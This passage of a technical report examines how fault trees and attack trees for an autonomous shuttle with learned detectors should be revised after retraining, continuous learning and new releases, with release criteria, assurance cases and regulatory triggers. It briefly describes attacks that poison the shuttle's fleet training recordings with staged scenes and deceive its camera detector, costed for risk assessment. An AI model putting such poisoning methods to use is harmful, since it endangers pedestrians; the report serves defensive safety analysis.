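mean time to failure = 1 ÷ (λ₁ + λ₂ + … + λₙ)

Suppose a drone in constant use breaks a rotor once in 1,000 hours and has one vulnerability with a score of 0.1. Its mean time to failure is 872 hours. If the database then adds a second vulnerability, with a score of 0.5, the mean time to failure drops to 474 hours, so the top event is likely to happen sooner.

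A shorter time to failure means a higher risk, but one passage in the paper describes a falling value as "a more secure and thus also more reliable state". A control loop that followed this passage literally would choose the most dangerous configuration available.

The researchers advise against using the result as an absolute prediction and use it only to compare configurations of the same system. That is sensible, but a comparison removes an error only if the error affects both sides equally. Suppose one configuration has the reliable rotors and a vulnerability with a score of 0.5, while another has no known vulnerability but breaks down once every 600 hours. With a 30-day period, the first has a mean time to failure of 509 hours, so the second looks better. With a 12-month period, the first has a mean time to failure of 927 hours and looks much better than the second.

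### What the toolchain misses after retraining

New model weights have no entry in a vulnerability database. If the shuttle's developers retrain a detector without changing its connections or libraries, SAFT-GT will find the same data flows, dependencies and vulnerabilities, so the attack branches will not change. The miss rates in the hand-drawn fault tree will not change either, so the result for release 2 would be the same as for release 1, although the risk has grown nearly fivefold. The toolchain would, however, detect an update to the library that runs the detectors.

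The toolchain would handle release 3 slightly better. If the poster map ran as a separate node, it would appear in the data flows, and the toolchain would search its software for vulnerabilities. But the hand-drawn tree has no event for a wrong map, so the toolchain would have nowhere to attach any vulnerabilities it found. The fleet recordings are outside the running system.

The database also makes little-studied software look safe, because SAFT-GT treats a component with no known vulnerabilities as if it had none. Replacing a well-studied library with an obscure one could therefore raise the calculated mean time to failure. One workshop participant similarly said that many successful attacks are never recorded.

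The toolchain lets people add branches by hand, which is a partial remedy. An analyst could add the branch "altered object deceives the camera detector" and record the attack's success rate in the latest tests and the model version tested. At each run, software could compare that version with the model file in use and withhold the result if they differ. The check would take a fraction of a second, but nobody has tried it with SAFT-GT, and the quadcopter study reports no learned component.

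### When adaptation is faster than analysis

At 30 kilometres an hour, the shuttle travels about seven kilometres in 860 seconds. If it switched off its camera and then waited for the result, it might meet five people in that time, with about a 5 per cent chance of failing to brake for at least one of them.

Better hardware helps only to a limited extent, because the number of possible fault combinations grows exponentially with the number of faults. Twenty possible faults give more than a million combinations. In *Runtime Model-Based Safety Analysis of Self-Organizing Systems with S#*, Habermaier, Eberhardinger and colleagues (2015) propose recomputing the minimal cut sets of a factory cell each time its robots and carts reorganise themselves. To save time, they skip any combination that contains a known cut set, and they separately analyse the faults that the cell can work around. They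 had not yet measured how much time this saves.

Priesterjahn measured run times, but at design time and for an analysis that also tracks how quickly failures spread. Restricting the analysis to the part of the system that a repair affects made it about 15 times faster for one long, simple model. But a branching model with only 76 nodes took more than five and a half hours, and the next larger one used up the computer's 72 gigabytes of memory.

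There are four practical responses when the analysis can't keep up:

| Response | Example in the shuttle | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Precompute the configurations | Look up the stored total for "camera off" | Covers only configurations on the list |
| Limit adaptation | Allow one optional change at a time, and no more until its result arrives | Can't hold back the reaction to a failure |
| Use a fallback mode | Slow to walking pace, or stop | The fallback needs its own analysis |
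| Delay the change | Wait at the stop until the analysis finishes | Works only for changes that are not urgent |

Precomputing is the best choice for anything that the designers can foresee. They can store a formula instead of a single number, an idea that Habermaier and colleagues take from earlier work on adaptive systems. With the camera on, the shuttle's formula is:

P ≈ s + (c × l) + m + b

The letters stand for the shared weakness, all other camera misses, all other lidar misses, a wrong map and a brake fault. The vehicle can insert new values into the formula almost instantly, as in the fog example, but a new component would need a new formula.

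For other changes, Priesterjahn recommends finding the longest time the analysis could take, which requires limiting the size of the models. Designers can then decide which changes the software may block. An unfamiliar vehicle can usually wait to join a convoy, but a repair can't wait. In one of the rail examples, detecting a sensor error takes up to 8 time units, triggering the repair up to 53 and carrying it out up to 86, and the failure can spread for all 147. Running the analysis during this sequence would give the failure more time to spread, so engineers have to analyse repairs beforehand.

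A fallback mode helps only if the parts it relies on don't share the weakness it is meant to cover. If the shuttle switched from its camera detector to its lidar detector, it would still miss many people in wheelchairs, because both detectors were trained on the same recordings. Driving at walking pace would help with late detections but not with people the lidar never detects. For this weakness, the shuttle needs a fallback that doesn't depend on either detector, such as stopping and calling a human operator.

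### Learning in operation

Learning in operation is the hardest case because it has no clear moment of change. SAFT-GT starts after a reconfiguration and the convoy software starts before one, so neither would be triggered if the camera detector adjusted its weights a little every day. A list of reachable configurations wouldn't be useful either, because the weights can take an enormous number of values while the structure stays the same. None of the studies above tested a component that learned while it was in use.

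Measuring the detector every day is not enough either. The shuttle has 5,000 encounters a week, or about 700 a day, and the camera detector should miss three or four people a day. Suppose the team could count every miss and raised an alarm at eight in a day. It would get a false alarm about once every 37 days, and if the miss rate doubled overnight, the alarm would have only a 40 per cent chance of going off on the first day. Joint misses are rarer still, so a new shared weakness could last for weeks before anyone had good evidence of it.

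Attackers also benefit if the shuttle learns every day. In release 3, the cheapest attack costs 5 to stage the scenes and 2 to wait for the next retraining. Daily learning almost eliminates the wait, so the cost falls towards 5. Attackers can also see the effect of a staged scene the next morning and improve the scene.

One way to keep the tree valid is to let only one of the two detectors learn. If the lidar detector stays fixed, its miss rate of 0.01 is still an upper bound on the joint miss rate, whatever the camera detector learns. With the map and the brakes included, the total is at most 0.0103. This is the same as with the camera switched off, because the calculation can't include any benefit from a detector whose current behaviour nobody has tested. The bound also requires that the camera detector can only add detections. It would no longer hold if the camera detector could overrule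 the lidar, as the poster map can.

An operator who needs a lower figure has to replace continuous learning with a series of updates. A copy of the detector can learn from each day's recordings while the vehicle runs a fixed version. The team can periodically test the copy together with the lidar detector and revise the tree before the vehicle starts using the copy.

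## Deciding whether an updated system may be released

Once the team has tested a new version and revised its trees, somebody has to decide whether the vehicles may use it. Suppose the shuttle's operator accepts a probability of at most 0.0003 per encounter that the shuttle fails to brake for a person. Release 1, at 0.00021, is within that limit. A reviewer can judge each later release in six steps:

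1. Compare the minimal cut sets of the old and new fault trees, and find the change that explains each difference.
2. Look for single failures that can now cause the top event by themselves.
3. Check whether any leaf relies on evidence that the update has made invalid.
4. Compare the total with the fixed limit, both overall and for each group of people.
5. Compare the cost of the cheapest attack with a fixed minimum.
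6. Record the decision, who made it, and how to return to the previous version.

The total comes fourth because an incomplete tree can make it misleadingly low. For example, the stale tree for release 2 gives a total of 0.00006, a fifth of the limit. Researchers have studied the methods in these steps separately, but nobody has tested the whole procedure on a series of real releases.

### Comparing the cut sets

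Two lists of cut sets can be compared only at the same level of detail. The release 1 tree has one leaf for all camera misses, while the redrawn tree has separate leaves for fog, the shared weakness and other misses. A literal comparison would show almost every set as new, so the reviewer should first group the finer leaves under the old names. Both lists also need the same cutoff, or a set that has become less likely may seem to have disappeared.

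| Cause of a failure to brake | Release 1 | Release 2 | Release 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera and lidar miss the person separately | 0.0002 | 0.00004 | 0.00004 |
| Both miss a person in a wheelchair | Not in the tree | 0.00096 | 0.00096 |
| Wrong map suppresses the detection | Not in the tree | Not in the tree | 0.0003 |
| Brake fault | 0.00001 | 0.00001 | 0.00001 |
| Total | 0.00021 | 0.00101 | 0.00131 |

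A cut set that loses a member deserves as much attention as a new cut set, because it means a safeguard is gone, as happened with the angle-of-attack sensors on the 737 MAX.

Counting members can mislead, though, because some members are circumstances rather than failures. In the redrawn tree, the wheelchair weakness is a set with two members, "person ahead uses a wheelchair" and "neither detector recognises a person in a wheelchair", and only the second is a failure. A reviewer who searched only for sets with one member would overlook the shuttle's largest risk, so the count should leave out circumstances such as fog, rain and the kind of person in the road.

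### Why the limit has to be fixed

It is tempting to accept any release that is only slightly worse than the last one. If the operator releases monthly and permits a 10 per cent rise each time, the risk after a year can reach

1.1¹² ≈ 3.1

times its starting value. From 0.00021, it would pass 0.0003 at the fourth release and reach 0.00066 at the twelfth. Every reviewer could truthfully report that the release had met the rule.

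A stricter percentage doesn't solve the problem. To hold the yearly rise in the failure rate to 10 per cent, each monthly release could raise it by only 0.8 per cent, which no test would detect. Detecting even a 10 per cent rise from a rate of 0.00021 by counting failures would take nearly 8 million encounters with each release, or about 30 years of driving at 5,000 encounters a week.

The FDA recommends that makers of AI medical devices compare each modified version with both the original device and the last modified one. Measuring the permitted rise in risk from the original stops small losses from compounding, but it ties the standard to how good the original was. A fixed limit can instead be based on what the public or a regulator will accept. Comparing with the last release is still useful because it can reveal a problem while the total risk is well below the limit.

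A limit on the average failure rate per encounter does not cap the total number of failures. At 5,000 encounters a week, a limit of 0.0003 allows 78 failures to brake a year, and adding a second route of the same size would double that without any release breaching the limit. The operator therefore also needs a limit on failures per year.

An average can also hide a high failure rate in a small group. Suppose wheelchair users accounted for one encounter in 1,000 instead of four in 1,000. The release 2 total would then be about 0.00029, and the release would pass, although the shuttle would fail to brake for 24 per cent of the wheelchair users it met. The reviewer should apply a limit to each group that the tree distinguishes. Showing that the failure rate for wheelchair users is below 0.0003 takes about 10,000 staged encounters without a failure. An operator who can't run that many could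 set a looser limit for small groups, but should set it before seeing the results and explain why those people get weaker evidence of protection.

### Expired evidence

For each leaf, the reviewer checks the expiry conditions in its record against the change record. A leaf whose evidence has expired needs either a new test or a cautious bound in place of the old value. If the total stays within the limit with the cautious bound, the team can release first and refine the value later. But if the team had retrained both detectors without testing them together, the cautious bound of about 0.005 would put the total far above the limit, and the release would have to wait for the joint test.

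The limit applies to the upper end of the total's plausible range. Release 1 has a best estimate of 0.00021, but bringing the upper end below 0.0003 takes a little over 100,000 encounters, assuming the expected 20 or so joint misses occur.

### The cheapest attack, the record and the way back

The attack tree needs a fixed minimum attack cost for the same reason that the fault tree needs a fixed limit. Suppose the operator requires every attack to cost at least $50,000, which it considers beyond the means of casual attackers. A low accident rate can't compensate for a cheaper attack, because the accident total doesn't include attacks.

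The decision record should contain:

- the versions of the models, data, software and trees
- the differences between the cut sets, with the reason for each
- the expired leaves, and the new test or bound for each
- the total, its range and the limit
- the names of whoever prepared the trees, reviewed them and made the decision
- any objections, and why the decision-maker overruled them
- the observation that would trigger a return to the previous version, who may order it, and how long it takes.

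An entry for objections might have helped OpenAI to take its expert testers' doubts about the GPT-4o update more seriously.

The previous version also needs a valid tree if the operator might roll back to it. If the operator raised the shuttle's speed to 30 kilometres an hour after installing release 2, going back to release 1 at that speed would create a condition that nobody had assessed. The rollback plan would have to restore the old speed as well as the old models. Rolling back can also reintroduce a security flaw that the update fixed.

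### The tree inside an assurance case

An assurance case is a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe, and it usually refers to other documents for its evidence. Wei, Foster and colleagues (2024), in *ACCESS*, include safety analyses among these documents and note that changing any of them can invalidate the case. They also describe Goal Structuring Notation, the most widely used notation for such arguments. Its goals are claims, its strategies explain how smaller claims support a larger one, and its solutions point to the evidence.

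The shuttle's trees could support an argument like this:

- **The shuttle is acceptably safe for people ahead of it on its present route**
  - A. The fault tree contains every known cause. *Evidence: change record and hazard search*
  - B. The gates and shared events show how the causes combine. *Evidence: joint test of the detectors*
  - C. Each leaf has a justified value. *Evidence: test records*
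  - D. The total is below the limit. *Evidence: calculation from the tree*
  - E. No known attack costs less than the minimum. *Evidence: attack tree*

Retraining the camera detector reopens claim C for that detector's leaves. This reopens D, which uses those leaves' values, and in turn the top claim. Training both detectors on the same recordings also reopens B, and would do so even if every leaf kept its value. The poster map reopens A. The evidence about the brakes remains valid, so the team doesn't need to repeat those tests.

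People mostly trace such effects by hand, sometimes with no recorded links between the documents, according to a survey that Wei and colleagues cite. Their tool traces changes from engineering documents to the claims that depend on them, and they applied it to an autonomous underwater vehicle.

*Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (Abeywickrama, Fisher and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to manage reopened claims throughout a system's life. Engineers label each claim with details such as the monitor that checks it in operation, the confidence level below which it reopens, and the cost of replacing its evidence. After an update, they classify the affected claims as valid, invalid or uncertain. They then plan new proofs, simulations or reviews for the invalid and uncertain claims, ordered by cost and by how critical each claim is for safety.

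The demonstration covered only the design stage. The researchers modelled an illustrative robot that patrols four points in a nuclear store, slows down when radiation rises, and halts when radiation becomes critical. The program PRISM calculated results such as the probability that the robot enters a forbidden zone. Whenever an engineer saves the file that lists the properties to check, a plug-in reruns PRISM and rebuilds the corresponding part of the assurance case. The demonstration showed that software can keep a claim consistent with the calculated result it rests on. The researchers still inserted the labels and linked the results of a second verification tool by hand.

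Connecting a fault tree in this way requires care over what triggers a recalculation. The robot's failure probabilities are in a different file from the properties. If an engineer doubled the chance of straying into a forbidden zone from 0.01 to 0.02 per move, the risk over a four-move patrol could rise from about 3.9 to 7.8 per cent. Judging by the published description, the plug-in would keep the old result until somebody saved the property file again. For the shuttle, a new leaf value or model version would also have to trigger the recalculation.

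Abeywickrama and colleagues defer monitoring during operation, later updates and learned components to future work. Their framework is a sensible plan for reopening claims after a model update, but there is no evidence yet of how well it works for that purpose.

### Which changes trigger an official reassessment

Regulators and standards bodies draw the line between a routine update and a new assessment in different places. This is the position in December 2026:

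| Text | What triggers a new assessment or analysis | Fault tree or attack tree |
|---|---|---|
| FDA guidance on predetermined change control plans | A significant change outside the authorised plan, or a planned change made in a different way | Not required |
| EU AI Act | An unforeseen change that affects compliance, or a new intended purpose | Silent |
| UN Regulation 155 (vehicle cybersecurity) | A change that affects the vehicle type's cybersecurity or the documents behind its approval | Silent, but requires a risk assessment |
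| UN Regulation 156 (vehicle software updates) | An update that affects a type-approved system | Silent |
| ISO/SAE 21434 (vehicle cybersecurity engineering) | A modified component, a new operating environment or a newly found weakness | Names attack trees as an option |
| ISO/PAS 8800 (AI safety in road vehicles) | A change to the AI system, its data or its conditions of use | Requires safety analysis, but not a fault tree |

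None of these texts requires a tree. For road vehicles, the demand for fault trees comes from the older ISO 26262.

In the United States, a significant change to a medical device generally needs a new submission to the FDA. According to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*, US law makes an exception for changes that are consistent with an authorised plan, if the device remains safe and effective. The FDA published detailed guidance on these plans in December 2024 and reissued it in August 2025.

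Under the FDA's 2024 text, a plan can cover retraining on new data of the same type, new sources of the same input and a limited range of new inputs, but the device must keep its intended use. The manufacturer sets acceptance criteria in advance. If a modified version fails them because of a problem with the plan, the manufacturer records the failure and doesn't implement the change. Plans can include automatic updates and different updates for different hospitals. The FDA suggests setting clear boundaries for automatic updates, and a fault tree could help define them. For example, the plan might permit any retraining that leaves the minimal cut sets unchanged and keeps the total risk and each group's risk within their limits.

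A study by Patryk Dabek and colleagues, reported by RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals, found that most makers of AI devices were not using such plans. The FDA's broader guidance on managing AI devices over their whole life has been a draft since January 2025. Taylor (2026) reports in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* that the agency aims to finish it in the 2027 fiscal year.

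**The EU AI Act** requires the provider of a high-risk system to repeat the conformity assessment after a *substantial modification*. This is a change after release that the provider did not plan for in the first assessment and that either affects compliance with the rules for high-risk systems or alters the system's intended purpose. For systems that keep learning in use, a change does not count as substantial if the provider determined it in advance and documented it at the first assessment. A detector's daily learning would qualify for this exemption only if the provider had specified what could change and how the detector's performance might vary. A company that substantially modifies somebody else's high-risk system takes on the provider's duties, which may apply to anyone who fine-tunes a bought-in model.

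The EU AI Act's high-risk rules don't apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act in July 2026. The law firm Arthur Cox gives 2 December 2027 as the new start date for uses such as critical infrastructure and employment, and other high-risk systems follow in 2028. According to CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), the EU's AI Office was still developing guidelines on substantial modification in June 2026.

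Most of the Act would not apply directly to the shuttle. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that motor vehicles belong to a group of products to which only a few articles apply. Those articles do not include the duty to repeat the assessment. A healthcare assistant that counted as a high-risk medical device would be covered.

The legal classes are also a poor guide to what belongs in a tree. Under the amending regulation, an AI system intended solely for user assistance or convenience doesn't fulfil a safety function. The shuttle's passenger assistant might well fit that description, but it would still need a leaf once it could open the doors.

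**UN Regulations 155 and 156** are the closest to the shuttle's case. In countries that apply them, a manufacturer needs one management system for cybersecurity and another for software updates before it can get a vehicle type approved. Under Regulation 155, it must keep its risk assessment current and notify the approval authority of relevant changes. The authority can accept a change or demand further assessment. Release 3's switch to fleet recordings opens a route for attackers without altering the vehicle, so a manufacturer that looked only at the vehicle might think it had nothing to notify.

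Regulation 156 requires manufacturers to assess whether each update affects type-approved systems, changes the vehicle's functions or affects its safe operation, and to record the result. If an over-the-air update fails or stops halfway, the vehicle must be able to restore the previous version or reach a safe state. Release 2 would install successfully and then perform badly, so the operator can't rely on this provision for its rollback plan.

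ISO/SAE 21434 requires engineers to identify the paths by which an attacker could carry out each threat and to rate how feasible each path is. It gives attack trees as an example of a method that works down from the threat, and also allows methods that work up from known weaknesses. Engineers can base the feasibility rating on the effort an attack takes, on CVSS, or on where the attacker has to be. Whichever they choose, they still need a measured success rate for attacks on the model itself.

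ISO/PAS 8800, which builds on ISO 26262 and ISO 21448, covers errors that AI components make even when they work as built. It requires developers to analyse how such errors could arise and lead to harm, make an assurance argument, and keep that argument valid in operation. A fault tree with leaves for deficiencies is one way to do the analysis, and the assurance argument is the natural place to record which leaves need to be reassessed after an update.

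### Release 2: rejected

| Check | Release 2 | Release 3 |
|---|---|---|
| New cut sets since release 1 | Both detectors miss a person in a wheelchair | The same, and a wrong map suppresses a detection |
| New single cause | Yes | Yes, two |
| Expired evidence | All detector leaves, since retested | As for release 2, plus the training-data branch of the attack tree |
| Total (limit 0.0003) | 0.00101: fails | 0.00131: fails |
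| Cheapest attack (minimum $50,000) | $80,000: passes | $7,000: fails |
| Decision | Reject, and keep release 1 in service | Reject, and redesign the use of the map |

Release 2 comes out at more than three times the limit. The joint test found only five joint misses, so their rate is uncertain, but even the low end of the plausible range, about 0.0003, would use up the whole limit before any brake faults are counted. More testing is therefore unlikely to bring the release within the limit. The reviewer would reject it on the wheelchair result alone, because the shuttle fails to brake for nearly a quarter of the wheelchair users it meets.

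Restrictions would not help much. Driving more slowly would not fix this weakness, and keeping the shuttle away from places where wheelchair users go would be hard to enforce and would deny them the service.

A better interim step might be to combine the new camera detector with the release 1 lidar detector, which the developers had trained on separate recordings. If their misses were independent, the total would be (0.005 × 0.02) + 0.00001 = 0.00011, well within the limit. The team would have to test the pair together and include extra encounters with wheelchair users, because the new camera detector misses so many of them that detecting them would depend almost entirely on the lidar.

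### Release 3: rejected

The reviewer should compare release 3 with release 1, the last version that passed, not the rejected release 2. If the reviewer compared it with release 2, the map would be the only new cause, and the wheelchair weakness would look as if it had already been accepted.

Repairing the detectors would not be enough, because the map and the brakes exceed the limit by themselves. Even if the shared weakness were removed completely, the total would be about 0.00035. The estimate for the map is uncertain, but even if every leaf were at the favourable end of its range, the total for release 3 as built would be about 0.0004.

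The developers could drop the map and accept some needless braking at posters. With the repaired detectors, this would reduce the total to about 0.00005. Alternatively, they could let the braking software ignore a detection only when the map marks a poster *and* a separate lidar check finds a flat surface there. A wrong map alone could then no longer cause the top event. If the check wrongly reported a flat surface in 10 per cent of the cases where the map was wrong, that branch would contribute 0.00003 and the total would be about 0.00008. The 10 per cent is only a design target until the team has tested the check on real people standing where the map wrongly marks a poster.

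The cheap attack is a separate reason to reject the update, and none of these repairs affects it. Even with stricter checks on the fleet's recordings, the attack might cost only $40,000, which is still below the minimum. The operator should keep fleet recordings out of the training data until it has better evidence for the checks.
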